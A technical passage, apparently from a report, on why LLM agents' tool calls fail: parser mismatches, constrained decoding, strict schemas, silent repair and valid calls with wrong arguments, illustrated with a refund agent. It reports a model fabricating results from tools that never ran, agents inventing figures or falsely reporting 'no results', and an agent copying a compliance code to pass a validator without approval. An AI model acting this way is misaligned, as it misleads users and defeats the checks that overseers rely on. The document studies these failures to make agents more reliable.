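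The cause is unclear, and there may be more than one. ACE Blog's *Fixing "The model's tool call could not be parsed" in Claude Code* argues that the model uses up its output limit on reasoning before it writes the call. That explanation fits poorly with a bug report described in claudehowto's *The model's tool call could not be parsed (retry also failed) が出るときに見えていたこと* (2026), in which the failed replies contained only 164 to 1,093 tokens. That report concerned Opus 4.7, so at least the error message is not unique to Opus 4.8. A second report on Opus 4.8 lists the corrupted words "court", "call", "count", "caught" and "co". Both reports were closed for inactivity, with no fix stated.

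Users also complain that the model describes results from tools that never ran. *Why does Claude Code's Opus 4.8 fabricate tool results?* (2026) collects several such bug reports, including one in which a batch of parallel calls was partly cancelled and the model invented the missing output. By early June, more than 60 people had reacted to the main report of calls that could not be parsed. This suggests that the fault affected more than a handful of users, but the failure rate can't be calculated without a count of sessions.

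### Which failures raise an alarm

When Pi rejects a call because of an invented field, the agent sees an error and usually needs only one extra step. A call to a tool that the request did not offer also produces an error, provided that the server or the harness checks the name. If the parser never finds a call, the agent sees no error. In the Kimi case, vLLM's parser did raise an error over the short identifiers, but on the server, where a customer of a hosted service would not normally see it. When Claude Code's markers were corrupted, some users saw an error message and others saw only stray text.

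A parser can also change a call and pass it on. The software company Red Hat describes a parser that looks for a field called "arguments" when the model has written "parameters", and so may pass an empty set of values to the tool. If the refund agent were calling `create_refund`, the missing charge identifier would cause an error. But a tool that lists charges, if its filters were optional, would run without the date the agent asked for and return charges from every day. The agent would then search the wrong list for duplicates. Red Hat also describes parsers that take only the first of several calls in a reply, so a request for three refunds would produce one.

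NVIDIA's *Tool Calling Probe Snapshot for Dynamo 1.2* (2026) reports a more dangerous alteration. Some of its probes of Dynamo, the company's software for serving models, asked for an argument containing text that resembled a call marker. With Google's Gemma 4 31B, the server returned a properly structured call but cut off a database command just before that text. If the lost part were the condition that limits which records to delete, the database would delete far too many and report success. Few ordinary arguments contain such text, but it could appear when an agent copies customers' messages into its calls.

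Silent repair carries a smaller version of the same risk. If a model adds `requireUnique` to an edit, Claude Code filters out the field and makes the edit anyway. The result is usually right, since the rest of the call is correct. But the name suggests that the edit should go ahead only if the old text appears exactly once in the file, and filtering out the field drops that condition. Suppose the refund agent invented a field called `skip_if_disputed`. A forgiving harness would delete the field and pay the customer, whereas a strict one would return an error and give the model a chance to look up the dispute.

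### Why an upgrade or a new provider can bring them back

A call reaches the tool only if the template, the model and the parser follow the same conventions, and different organisations often maintain these components. Red Hat warns that a parser written for one model's format can fail when an operator switches models or an update slightly changes the format. This failure doesn't cause a crash, so the logs may look normal.

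Even copies of a model with the same name can follow different conventions. Moonshot fixed the template faults in the files that accompany Kimi K2, and the vLLM post tells users to check that their copy is recent enough. A provider that downloaded the model before the fix and never updated those files could still be losing calls while charging the same price.

A provider's good record with one model may not carry over to the next. In Moonshot's November 2025 tests, all of DeepInfra's tool calls with Kimi K2 were valid, but with the newer Kimi K2 Thinking, 87% were. Chutes replied with tool calls to 3,657 requests with the newer model, compared with 1,958 for Moonshot's own service. An agent using Chutes would therefore have acted in many situations where the same model on Moonshot's service would have answered in text.

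The problem returned with a later model on different software. In June 2026, NVIDIA ran 36 probes on Kimi K2.6 with Dynamo 1.2.0, and 22 failed. Eighteen of the failures arose at the parser or the interface around it, mostly because the text of a call ended up in the model's reasoning, which no harness would check for calls. Three more were timeouts. With the development version of Dynamo, only two probes failed, and NVIDIA attributed both failures to the model. Updating the server did not help with OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS 120B, for which 14 of 48 probes failed with either version. NVIDIA attributed 12 of those failures to the model or could not clearly assign them.

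Some upgrades cause explicit errors. Digital Matters' *Claude Opus 5.5 Migration* (2026) lists four kinds of request that Opus 5 accepted and Opus 5.5 rejects with an error, including requests that force the model to call a tool. PHP Boy Scout's *The model that wouldn't be forced* (2026) describes a program that got structured output by forcing Claude to call a nonexistent tool, and that stopped working after the upgrade. An error like this is much easier to diagnose than a missing call, but if the agent runs at two in the morning and nobody sees the error, no refunds go out that night.

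The harness can change while the model stays the same. One of the three changes behind the complaints about Claude Code in April was an attempt to save computation that dropped the model's earlier reasoning from the history. Users noticed worse work, and Anthropic had to trace the cause from their reports. In Ronacher's experiment, however, removing earlier reasoning made malformed calls less frequent, so fewer malformed calls don't guarantee that a change has improved the agent's work overall.

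An operator can test for lost calls before switching to a new version by replaying saved requests through the old and new versions and comparing the replies, as Moonshot's test does. The operator has to compare how many calls each version makes as well as how many are valid. The requests should also include long histories with earlier tool calls, because short, fresh prompts would have missed the faulty identifiers in Kimi K2 and the invented fields in Opus 4.8. For the refund agent, a simple test is to replay a night with a known number of duplicate charges against a test copy of the payment service, then count the refunds.

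## Enforcing the format: constrained decoding, validation and repair

Strict mode stopped the model from inventing fields in Ronacher's test session, and Moonshot prevents calls to unavailable tools in much the same way. Both use constrained decoding, in which the server blocks any token that would break the schema as the model generates the call. A harness can instead let the model write freely, check the finished call, and then retry it, repair it or stop. Either approach can bring format errors close to zero, but some versions of both can also turn an error that would have been caught into one that goes unnoticed.

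### How constrained decoding works

At each step, a language model assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, and the serving layer draws one of them. Constrained decoding adds a filter before the draw:

1. Before generation starts, the server compiles the tool schema into a grammar, a set of rules that determines which strings are valid calls.
2. As the model writes, the server tracks its position in the grammar, such as "inside the arguments of `create_refund`, about to name a field".
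3. The server masks every token that cannot continue a valid call from that position, which means setting its probability to zero.
4. It scales up the remaining probabilities so that they add up to 1, draws a token and updates the position.

If p(t) is the model's probability for token t, s is the position in the grammar and A(s) is the set of tokens allowed there, the new probability is:

```
p'(t) = p(t) / Z    if t is in A(s)
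p'(t) = 0           otherwise

Z = the sum of p(u) over every token u in A(s)
```

Suppose the refund agent has written the charge identifier and a comma, so a field name comes next. The model leans towards `amount` but gives some probability to an invented field, `skip_if_disputed`. If each name is a single token, Z is 0.6 + 0.2 = 0.8, and the probabilities change as follows:

| Next field | Model's probability | After masking |
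|---|---|---|
| `amount` | 0.6 | 0.75 |
| `reason` | 0.2 | 0.25 |
| `skip_if_disputed` | 0.2 | 0 |

The mask works here only if the schema forbids unlisted fields. JSON Schema, the language in which developers write tool schemas, permits them unless `additionalProperties` is set to false, and the refund agent's original schema doesn't set it. OpenAI requires that setting in strict mode, and also requires the developer to list every field as compulsory and to permit `null` for those that are really optional. A strict version of the refund schema would look like this:

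```json
{
  "type": "object",
  "properties": {
    "charge": {"type": "string"},
    "amount": {"type": ["integer", "null"]},
    "reason": {"type": ["string", "null"],
               "enum": ["duplicate", "fraudulent",
                        "requested_by_customer", null]}
  },
  "required": ["charge", "amount", "reason"],
  "additionalProperties": false
}
```

If the developer forgets the `null`, the model has to give one of the three reasons even when none fits, and one of those reasons triggers a block on the customer's card.

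Computing a mask for the whole vocabulary at every step could slow the server down. MLC's *XGrammar-2* (2026) describes how XGrammar, an open-source library for constrained decoding, avoids this by computing many of the masks in advance, when it compiles the schema. An agent also needs to reason and write messages in prose, so the library uses "structural tags". The model writes freely until it produces the marker that opens a tool call, and the grammar then applies until the call closes.

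With structural tags, the model still decides whether to make a call, but the grammar never takes effect if the opening marker is missing or garbled. Such a grammar would not have helped the Claude Code users whose calls began with "count" or "court".

### Retrying, repairing and stopping

Without constrained decoding, the harness needs a rule for malformed calls. The simplest is to reject the call and let the model try again. This is safe even for refunds, because a call that fails validation never reaches the payment service. However, the serving layer has to detect that the model attempted a call. According to a reply in *Moonshotai/kimi-k2-instruct-0905 errors with tool calls*, a thread on the forum of the model provider Groq, the company made its parser more aggressive at detecting failed calls, so customers now receive an error and can resend the request.

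If 20% of attempts fail and the attempts are independent, the chance that three in a row fail is 0.2³ = 0.8%. The real figure is probably higher, because all three attempts share the same history, and faults like the one Ronacher found depend on that history. If attempts fail 80% of the time in a quarter of sessions and never fail in the rest, the average failure rate is still 20%, but the chance of three failures is 0.25 × 0.8³ = 12.8%, 16 times as high. Whenever the failure rate varies between sessions, the average chance of three failures exceeds the cube of the average rate.

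Failed calls left in the history can lead to more failures, since models tend to imitate earlier calls. An error message that names the faulty field helps, because it gives the model information that a blind retry lacks. After two failures, a harness would probably do better to change the history, for example by deleting the malformed calls, than to resend it unchanged.

An error message can also lead an agent to satisfy a check without meeting its purpose. The Agentic AI Foundation's *Improving Tool-Call Reliability with JSON Schema 2020-12* describes a demonstration in which an agent needs a compliance code to transfer more than $10,000. A validator rejects a call that lacks the code before it reaches the ledger, and returns an error that the agent can use to correct the call. But the schema contains the only acceptable code, so the agent can copy it. The foundation acknowledges that a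 real system would verify the approval on the server and would not publish the code. If a bank skipped that verification, its retry loop would encourage the agent to supply a code for a transfer that nobody had approved.

Silent repair avoids the extra step, but if the log stores only the repaired call, the recorded error rate is zero however many calls needed fixing. An upgrade could double the number of malformed calls, and the operator wouldn't find out until the repair code failed to fix one. If Ronacher's hypothesis about the newer Claude models is right, repair during training also prevents the learning process from registering the mistakes.

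Some repairs also change what the call does. Turning the string "4000" into the integer 4000 is harmless. But if the model writes "$40.00" and the repair code strips the dollar sign and rounds to a whole number, the result is 40, and the payment service, which takes amounts in cents, refunds 40 cents. Rejecting the string would have produced an error, but after the repair the wrong refund goes through silently. A well-designed harness would repair only faults with one plausible correction, log the original call and tell the model what it changed.

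The harness can also stop, for that customer or for the whole run, and notify a person. Stopping delays the customer, but it suits an action that is hard to reverse. The harness has to count the failures itself, because nobody reads the model's messages during an unattended run.

### Where strict mode is available

Anthropic's *Structured outputs on the Claude Developer Platform* (2025) announced strict schemas as a public beta in November 2025, and they became generally available in February 2026. According to Anthropic's *Strict tool use*, setting `strict: true` on a tool guarantees that the arguments match the schema and that the tool name is valid. The company's tools for controlling a computer or a browser do not accept the setting. A request can include at most 20 strict tools, and Anthropic's *Structured outputs* advises developers who have more than 20 tools to reserve the setting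 for the ones where a violation would cause real problems. The shop's `create_refund` is one of these.

OpenAI recommends always leaving strict mode on, but its two interfaces have different defaults. Google Cloud's *Vertex AI v1 API* lists a "Validated" mode that constrains Google's models to produce either function calls or natural language.

vLLM's support for the `strict` flag depends on the version. In v0.23, the server accepted the flag for compatibility with existing programs, but the flag had no effect on decoding. In automatic mode, where the model chooses whether to call a tool, nothing constrained the arguments, so vLLM recommended forcing a call whenever the schema mattered. According to later vLLM documentation, the flag now works in automatic mode if the model's parser supports structural tags.

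The version that introduced this change is less clear. Ubicloud's *Fixing Tool-Call Accuracy in vLLM* says v0.31 added constrained decoding, while NVIDIA's *Structural Tag (Guided Decoding for Tool Calls)* describes structural tags already working in v0.30.0. Both may be right, because vLLM added support one model at a time. Seven-Streams (2026) proposed a change in *feat* that extended vLLM's structural tags to more models, and the project merged it in May. vLLM's *Kimi K3 Is Here* (2026) describes constrained tool calls for that model from its launch in July.

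| Service or software | Setting | Effect when the model chooses whether to call |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | `strict: true` | Constrains the arguments and the tool name |
| OpenAI, Responses interface | Attempted by default | Falls back to unconstrained calls if it cannot convert the schema |
| OpenAI, Chat Completions interface | `strict: true`, off by default | Constrains the arguments |
| vLLM v0.23 | `strict: true` accepted | None |
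| vLLM, later versions | `strict: true` on at least one tool | Constrains the arguments if the parser supports it |
| NVIDIA Dynamo | On by default | May leave calls unconstrained without an error |

Several of these systems can leave a call unconstrained without returning an error. When OpenAI falls back to non-strict mode, it marks the tool as `strict: false` in its response. With vLLM v0.23, operators could find this out only by reading the manual. Operators can test for enforcement by telling the model, on a test copy, to write the amount as a string. If many attempts all produce integers, the server is probably enforcing the schema.

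### Richer schemas in the Model Context Protocol

The July 2026 release of the Model Context Protocol, confirmed on the project's blog, lets tool authors write more demanding schemas. The protocol made 2020-12 its default version of JSON Schema in November 2025 but restricted which parts of it a tool could use. According to the Model Context Protocol (2026) change log, a tool's input schema may now use any keyword in that version. The Model Context Protocol proposal keeps only the requirement that the arguments as a whole form an object. A tool's output schema can now describe any JSON value.

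A tool author can therefore write conditional rules, such as requiring an approval field on every refund above $500. In earlier versions, such rules often had to go in the description, where the model could overlook them, or in the tool's own code.

Constrained decoding does not yet support everything in these schemas. NVIDIA's Dynamo rejects a request if a strict tool's schema contains `if`, `then` or `oneOf`, so it would reject the demonstration schema for bank transfers in strict mode, which uses all three. Anthropic's interface does not support numerical limits in strict schemas, such as a minimum refund of 100 cents. That minimum would have blocked the 40-cent refund, but it would also block a genuine refund of less than a dollar. Developers who want such rules have to check the finished call, in the harness or in the tool itself.

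### How much schema accuracy improves

MLC tested its own library, XGrammar-2, with four models on single and parallel calls from the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard, a widely used benchmark. Every constrained call matched its schema. The share of correct outputs also rose, and smaller models gained the most. However, the tasks were much simpler than a long agent session. Ubicloud, a cloud company that had maintained its own modified version of vLLM for this purpose, also reports 100% schema accuracy with newer Kimi and DeepSeek models.

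These results fit Moonshot's comparison of providers, in which its own constrained service made no schema errors. That comparison also shows that constrained decoding can hide a model's weakness as effectively as silent repair. A customer who used Kimi K2 only through Moonshot would never have seen a malformed call and would have had no warning before switching to a provider that didn't constrain its output.

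A tool call can match the schema and still be wrong. In a 100-item test by Seven-Streams, Qwen3.6-27B with structural tags matched the schema every time but made the correct call 94% of the time.

### What a valid call does not guarantee

According to its manual, vLLM guarantees "a validly-parsable function call - not a high-quality one". A required field forces the model to supply a value, even if it lacks the information to choose the right one. In an example from Anthropic's *Tool use with Claude*, a user asks "What's the weather?" without naming a place, and Claude might either ask for the location or call the tool with "New York, NY".

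The schema guarantee also has exceptions. If the reply reaches its length limit in the middle of a call, the arguments may be incomplete. If the model refuses a request for safety reasons, the refusal takes precedence over the schema. In both cases Anthropic returns a stop reason that the harness can check.

A third exception gives no such signal. The reply completes normally, but a value from a fixed list may come back with different capitalisation, such as "Conversation Topic 3" where the schema has "Conversation topic 3". *Strict tool use* says developers don't need to validate and retry strict calls, but these exceptions are a good reason to validate them anyway.

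Forcing a call creates another problem, because an agent's loop ends when the model replies without one. If the server requires a call at every step, the refund agent can't finish, ask a question or decline. On a night without duplicate charges, it would have to keep calling tools. A developer who forces calls should therefore add tools for finishing the run and for asking a person a question.

Anthropic's *Define tools* describes combining a forced call with strict mode, which guarantees that the model calls a tool and that the arguments match the tool's schema. Claude Opus 5.5 and Fable 5.1 no longer accept forced calls. According to PHP Boy Scout, Anthropic's migration guide recommends strict mode with automatic tool choice for real tools. Any call the model makes is then valid, but the model may not call a tool.

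### Whether masking makes calls worse

Masking removes invalid calls, but it can also change how often each valid call occurs. Suppose the refund agent has just written the amount, and the schema makes the reason optional. The model either closes the call or writes a comma, each with probability 0.5. After a comma, it writes `reason` with probability 0.6 and an invented field, `skip_if_disputed`, with probability 0.4. Without a mask, 50% of calls end after the amount, 30% give a reason and 20% contain the invented field.

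If the harness rejected the invalid calls and started again each time, 62.5% of the accepted calls would omit the reason (0.5 / 0.8) and 37.5% would include it. With the mask, half of all calls include a reason. The mask allows the comma because it is legal, but the model can then only write `reason`, so every attempt to add a condition about disputes becomes a refund with a reason attached.

Masking changes only calls in which the model would otherwise have broken the grammar, because sampling from the rescaled probabilities is equivalent to sampling from the original ones and resampling whenever the token is forbidden. If a model breaks the grammar in 2% of calls, masking changes at most 2% of calls.

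This argument assumes that the grammar matches the format the model learned in training. If it doesn't, the model would break the grammar in almost every call, and the mask would change almost all of them. Most reports of trouble involve a mismatch like this or a forced call:

- A post in *The latest community version appears to be buggy*, a thread on NVIDIA's forum, explains that vLLM used to force every model to write calls in JSON, although Qwen 3.6 learned a different format. The first grammars for models' own formats then caused bugs at the point where reasoning ends and a call begins.
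- A user report, *tool_choice*, describes GLM-5.2 crashing or hanging on vLLM 0.24.0 when the request forced a call. The model tried to produce special tokens for which the grammar had no rule. An unattended agent could wait for such a reply until the request timed out.
- In *Function calling schema inconsistencies between functionCallingConfig mode ANY and AUTO*, a developer reports that Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite returned nested arguments incorrectly in forced mode but correctly in automatic mode.

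OpenAI warns that a model constrained by a custom grammar can produce long or repetitive output that follows the grammar but is wrong, and advises developers to keep grammars simple. NVIDIA warns that answers may become awkward if the model's instructions list tools but the server blocks the tokens that start a tool call. Neither company reports a measured rate for these problems.

Accuracy rose overall in MLC's results, which is evidence against a large loss. Masking may still have spoiled some calls while fixing a larger number. For a capable model with a grammar in its own format, the evidence and the 2% argument both suggest that any loss is small.

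The altered calls still matter for an unattended agent, because each would otherwise have triggered an error. Suppose the model is about to write "$40.00". The mask forbids the opening quotation mark, so the amount has to begin with a digit. The model may then write 4000, which is correct, or 40, which is valid but refunds only 40 cents. In the second case, the agent makes a wrong payment, whereas without strict mode it would have received an error that prompted a retry.

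An operator who runs the server could detect such cases by logging 1 − Z, the probability mass that the mask removed at each step. A high value inside the arguments of `create_refund` means the model was likely to write something the schema forbids without the mask. The harness could hold that refund until someone reviews it.

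## Valid calls with wrong arguments

A grammar can force the model to write a whole number for a refund, but 40 and 4000 both satisfy it, even if only one is the correct amount. Lookup calls have the same problem, and it is harder to notice because a search with the wrong arguments still returns a well-formed answer. The agent then acts on an answer to a different question.

### Four calls to one endpoint

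Li, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *SilentProbe*, sent four searches to one endpoint, meaning a single address in an API that handles one kind of request. The endpoint belongs to a commercial database of people. The calls differed only in how they gave the job level and the size of the company:

| Job level | Number of employees | Records returned |
|---|---|---|
| `vp` | `51,200` | 28,417 |
| `vice_president` | `51,200` | 0 |
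| `vp` | `51-200` | 160,884 |
| `vp` | Not given | 160,884 |

All four calls returned HTTP status 200, the standard code for success, and none of the responses contained an error. The service's term for a vice president is `vp`, and a range needs a comma between its two ends. The schema defines the job level only as a string, so `vice_president` passes the format check.

The search for `vice_president` produced a false zero. The service did not recognise the value and returned no matches. The search with a hyphen is a case of an ignored filter. The service dropped the condition on company size, so it returned the same count as the call with no size. About 82% of those 160,884 records fall outside the range the caller asked for.

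An agent that receives zero records might report that no such people exist, try another spelling or remove a filter, but one that receives 160,884 plausible records has no obvious reason to do any of these and would probably go on to the next step. If that step was to email the people on the list, about four in five recipients would work at companies of the wrong size.

Li, Guo and colleagues consider the ignored filter more dangerous, because an empty result at least looks suspicious. That seems right for research questions, but not for an agent that treats an empty list as permission to act. Suppose the shop's dispute tool labels open disputes `needs_response`, and the refund agent searches for `open`. It finds no disputes, issues the refund, and the customer gets the money twice. An ignored filter could do similar damage if the agent misnames the field for the order number. The agent may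 then receive every charge from that day, and two customers who each paid $40 could look like one customer charged twice.

### How often services hide these errors

Li, Guo and colleagues first audited 2,501 public API descriptions, which contain 721,320 parameters. Only 15.2% of the parameters had any rule that software could check, such as a format, a numerical limit or a list of permitted values. In 40.1% of the descriptions, at least one rule appeared only in prose.

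They also audited the endpoints available through Monid, a company that sells access to many data services through one interface. Lists of values that appeared only in prose were eight times as common there, at 2.4% of parameters against 0.3%. This is probably because programs generate many public descriptions from source code and copy the lists across, whereas people writing descriptions for agents tend to put the list in a sentence. Tools made for agents may therefore be worse in this respect than ordinary APIs.

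The researchers then tested live services through Monid. For each parameter, they sent a base call without it, a call with a valid value, and calls with altered values or names. The alterations imitated what a language model might plausibly write, such as a synonym, a plural or a different separator. They compared the number of results and the first five records:

- If the altered call matched the valid call, the service had understood the variant.
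- If it returned nothing while the valid call returned records, it was a false zero.
- If it matched the base call, the service had ignored the parameter.
- If it matched neither, the service had interpreted the value as something else.

The researchers sent the base call twice to check that the results were stable, and left out parameters that made no difference even with a valid value. This left 219 altered calls to services from 27 companies. Excluding the variants that the services understood, 44 of the remaining 172 calls (26%) failed silently. All 44 were among the 61 calls that broke rules stated only in prose, so 72% of those calls failed silently, compared with none of the 111 that broke a machine-readable rule.

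This contrast is partly due to the set-up, because Monid's validator rejected 110 of those 111 calls before they reached the service. The result shows that software can enforce a rule once it is in the schema, but not that the services enforce such rules themselves. An agent that calls a service without a validator might get a silent failure in these cases too.

The 26% is also not a rate for APIs in general, because the sample covers only cheap, read-only endpoints sold through one company, with which the researchers are affiliated, and the figure depends on how many prose-only rules they tested. But the behaviour is not limited to Monid's suppliers. Dip and colleagues found that 10 of 15 public research APIs ignored at least one plausibly misnamed filter.

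### What agents do with a false zero

Li, Guo and colleagues next gave ordinary English requests to 12 models. One search field, for a person's department, accepted at least 17 values, but its description gave only one example, `executive`. The models chose an unaccepted value in all 88 attempts that the researchers could score. They typically chose values such as `engineering and `human_resources`, while the service accepted terms such as `it` and `hr`. For two fields whose descriptions listed the accepted values, the models failed in only 9 of 178 attempts. When the researchers put the department values into the schema as a closed list, failures fell to 0 of 89.

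A model cannot learn such terms once and reuse them everywhere. The job-level field on this service accepts `executive` but returns nothing for `vp`, the correct value in the earlier search.

The researchers also let the models continue after the first call. Of these runs, 94 ended with zero records. In 11 of those, the model tried other values, but none worked. Most of the retries were synonyms, such as "security" and "cybersecurity" after "information security", when the accepted value was `it`. After a false zero, one model removed the filter and received 42.6 million records for every kind of employee.

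A separate model then classified the final answers. In 41% of the 94 runs, the agent told the user that no such people existed, and in 28% it did so without a caveat. In 12% it invented a figure. Many of the other answers were cautious, and a person reading one might have investigated. A caveat helps much less in an unattended run unless the harness is programmed to stop at one.

A different error occurred with a car-sales service. Its description gave the condition of a vehicle as "used or new", although the service also accepted `cpo`, for certified pre-owned. When the researchers asked for certified pre-owned cars, the models searched for `used` in all 23 attempts and received a list of ordinary used cars. Because the service executed these calls correctly, the error can be detected only by a comparison with the user's request, not by comparing results.

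### Which inputs produce which errors

Xiong, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Butterfly Effects in Toolchains*, studied where wrong arguments come from. They examined runs by ToolLLaMA, an open model trained to use tools, and sorted its errors into five types:

- **Missing information:** the model leaves out something the task needs. Asked to guess the gender of an Alex from the United States, a model sent the name without the country and still got an answer.
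- **Redundant information:** the model adds a condition that the user did not ask for, such as limiting a job search to the United States.
- **Hallucinated name:** the model invents a parameter that the tool does not have.
- **Task deviation:** the value conflicts with the request, for instance because it gives the wrong region, date or identifier.
- **Specification mismatch:** the value has the wrong type, format or range.

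Task deviations, unrequested conditions and missing optional fields can all pass a strict schema, so these errors are the most likely to be silent.

The researchers then took 600 runs for each of four models and altered the inputs in 15 ways, to see whether the models still chose the same arguments. Six alterations changed the tool's documentation, four changed the user's request and five changed the results that tools returned. The table gives the largest effects, with the range across the four models.

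| Source | Alteration | Error | Share of runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| User's request | Remove the first or last detail that a parameter needs | Task deviation | 42–59% |
| Tool documentation | Give the wrong data type | Task deviation | 14–49% |
| Tool documentation | Give the wrong data type | Specification mismatch | 21–24% |
| Tool documentation | Remove descriptions of required parameters | Missing information | 5–22% |
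| Tool results | Break the JSON format | Missing information | 2–10% |

Invented names stayed below 4% whatever the researchers changed, so the researchers attribute them to the models themselves. Redundant information had no single main source, though it was most common, at 12.5%, when GPT-3.5-Turbo had no descriptions of the required parameters.

The main results include no rate for unaltered inputs, which makes the smaller effects hard to interpret. Changing the naming style of fields in a tool's results should hardly matter, yet GPT-3.5-Turbo and GPT-4o-mini showed task deviations in about 19% of those runs. Their arguments probably differ from the original about that often even with unaltered inputs, and some of the differences may be harmless. Removing a detail from the request has a clear effect, raising the rate by a further 30 to 40 percentage points for these two models. The evidence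 that altered tool results cause task deviations is much weaker. All four models are also old, so the rates are weak evidence about current agents.

### Ambiguous requests

A model's wrong guess at a missing detail can still have effects after the user corrects it. In an example from *Exploring Agentic Tool-Calling Decisions via Uncertainty-Aligned Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a user asks to add a company's stock to a watchlist but doesn't name the company. The model guesses Apple and adds it. The user then specifies Zeta Corp, and the model adds that without removing Apple.

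More recent models also tend to proceed without asking. *AM-Bench* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested five models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, in four harnesses over 20,160 runs. The agents succeeded in 76.5% of runs with complete instructions, but in only 19.4% when the instructions omitted context, such as which data source to use. Across all runs with incomplete or ambiguous instructions, agents asked for clarification 8.5% to 10.7% of the time in three of the harnesses and 26.6% of the time in the fourth.

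Nobody answered the agents' questions, so an agent that sensibly stopped to ask could still fail the task. When the instructions left out a rule about what the agent was allowed to do, the agent still went ahead, finishing the task in 77.5% of runs and breaking the unstated rule every time. This was a harsh test, since the agent could hardly have known the rule.

*Coding Agents Are Guessing* (2026) tests a similar problem in server and software administration, where an unclear instruction can lead an agent to act on the wrong target. The benchmark credits only one safe action per task, so it may occasionally count a defensible choice as a mistake.

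*Entity Binding Failures in Tool-Augmented Agents* (2026) recommends that an agent ask a specific question before a high-risk action, such as whether the user means Alex Chen from the launch team or Alex Kumar from customer success. It also recommends recording the evidence for each choice. At two in the morning there is nobody to ask, so the refund agent would need a way to set aside an unclear case and continue with the others. An employee could use the recorded evidence to check the agent's choices the next day.

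### Outdated tool descriptions

A model can also pass a wrong argument by correctly following outdated instructions. *Robust Function Calling for LLM Agents Under Interface Drift* (2026) distinguishes between examples that still use old field names, renamed parameters, and new tools whose descriptions overlap with those of existing ones. If a service ignores an old filter name instead of rejecting it, the agent gets unfiltered results rather than an error. When Dip and colleagues gave seven open models documentation for nine real APIs with one filter name slightly wrong, the models reported a wrong count in 89.8% of runs. With the right documentation, they reported the correct count in 92.1%.

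A tool's defaults can change between versions while the names stay the same. Kim and Kang (2026), in *When Valid Tool Calls Change Meaning*, compared two versions of GitHub's server for the Model Context Protocol. Both accept a `create_repository` call that gives only a name, but version 1.4 creates a private repository and version 1.3 creates a public one. If an operator rolls back to version 1.3 after the model has written the call, the code becomes public even though the call is unchanged and still valid.

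Human approval does not necessarily prevent a changed default from altering what a call does. Kim and Kang built a test tool with a default recipient and changed the default while calls from GPT-5.6 Sol were waiting for permission. All 12 calls took effect under the new default. A simple remedy for the GitHub call is to set `private: true` explicitly, which requested a private repository in both versions.

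### Identifiers from the wrong result

Long runs contain many identifiers, and a model may copy the wrong one or write one that no tool returned. In a case from *From Evidence to Action* (2026), an earlier result included an instruction to submit the citation set `cites_filtered_v3`, but the agent submitted `cset_filtered_61`. The review's identifier was `rev_cutoff_61`, so the model may have mixed the two identifiers. The evaluator detected the mismatch and blocked the submission.

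*Towards Reliable Benchmarking* (Maekawa, Hassell and colleagues, 2025) measured such errors with artificial functions that each needed values returned by other functions. None of GPT-5's 6,054 recorded errors involved a nonexistent function or the wrong number of inputs. In 20.4% of the errors, the model gave the wrong value for a variable whose value an earlier step had already established. In the rest, it used a variable whose value it did not yet have, which is partly a problem of calling functions in the wrong order.

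The researchers then had every function restate all the values found so far. This added no new information but raised GPT-5's success rate from 62.5% to 81.3% on tasks that needed five functions. Two of the seven models gained little or did slightly worse. The functions had meaningless names and returned random three-digit numbers, so real tools, with more informative names, may cause less confusion.

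But real identifiers can be just as uninformative. *Who Verifies the Tools?* (2026) describes a research assistant for an archive of 17,807 historical documents. Its tools returned identifiers for documents and scanned pages without labelling which was which. If an agent passed a document's identifier to the scan tool, the tool returned an unrelated scan and reported success. In one production incident, an agent cited a document's identifier as a scan, which produced a valid-looking reference to the wrong item.

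### Wrong values in test scenarios

The argument scores in *Agent Seer* (Karumuri, Vemula and Lopes Pegna, 2026) measure the quality of test scenarios, not how often agents fail, because no agent attempted the scenarios. A language model wrote 337 scenarios from tool descriptions, including the calls an agent should make. Another model graded them and gave the arguments a perfect score in 42% of the graded records. Inaccurate values were the main flaw in 223 records, and wrong parameter names in only 11.

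They matter mainly to people who use such tests, because an agent could lose marks for a correct value if the expected value is wrong. They are also indirect evidence that values are harder for models to get right than names, since the model that wrote the scenarios had to fill in arguments from a tool's description, as an agent does. Tools with more parameters tended to score lower, although the correlation was weak (-0.29).

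### Who is responsible for a wrong argument

Responsibility depends on where the wrong value came from and why nothing flagged it. In an audit of scientific tools, Singh and colleagues found faults in agents, tool descriptions and APIs. One agent missed records of legal violations because it queried a clinical trials register poorly. A gene-expression tool returned values without their unit. An API for a repository of more than 61,000 entries had an undocumented limit on the number of results.

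Li, Guo and colleagues argue that silent failures are the fault of the interface, not the model. This is convincing for the department field, because every model failed and a closed list solved the problem. It is less convincing for the answer the user then received, because a model that gets zero records does not have to report that nobody in the United States works in engineering. The model is also clearly at fault when the right identifier is in its history and it sends a different one.

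A service that discards part of a request and reports success shares responsibility for the error, whoever made the original mistake, because only the service can report which conditions it applied. If the request contains a valid but wrong value, such as `used` for a certified pre-owned car, the service can't detect the error, and the fault lies with the model or the incomplete description.

### Interfaces that expose errors

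Several changes to a tool would turn these silent errors into loud ones:

| Change | Error it exposes | Error it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Reject unknown parameters | A misnamed filter | A wrong value in a real field |
| Use a closed list of values | `vice_president` instead of `vp` | A permitted value that does not fit the request |
| Use separate whole-number fields for a minimum and a maximum | `51-200` instead of `51,200` | The wrong numbers |
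| Return the filters that the service applied | An ignored filter | A filter that the agent never sent |
| Label identifiers by type and check the label | A document's identifier sent to the scan tool | The identifier of the wrong scan |
| Require an explicit value for important settings | Reliance on a default that may change | A wrong explicit value |

Dip and colleagues advise API developers to reject unknown parameters. Rejecting them could break older programs that send harmless extra fields, which may be why some services ignore unknown parameters. A developer who can't change the service can put the same check in the tool that calls it.

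The error message should also list the permitted values, as Monid's validator did in all 113 of its rejections. The services themselves rejected 14 calls with only "Invalid input: HTTP 400", so the agent has to guess what to change.

A closed list has to be complete, since strict mode forces the model to choose a value even when none fits. The car service's list would need `cpo`, or at least a value such as `other`.

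Returning the applied filters is useful because the harness can compare them with the call. If the refund agent misnamed the order field, the response might look like this:

```json
{
  "applied_filters": {"date": "2026-12-04"},
  "ignored_parameters": ["order_no"],
  "total": 312
}
```

The harness could then stop before the agent looked for duplicates among 312 unrelated charges. The service has to report the filters it actually applied, because copying them from the request would make the ignored filter appear to have worked.

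Tools should also have as few parameters as possible. When Li, Guo and colleagues showed the models all 20 parameters of one endpoint, two models filled in, on every call, a field whose value they could not have known, such as the marker for the next page of results. Five other models never did this. The problem disappeared when the tool had only the three parameters the task needed.

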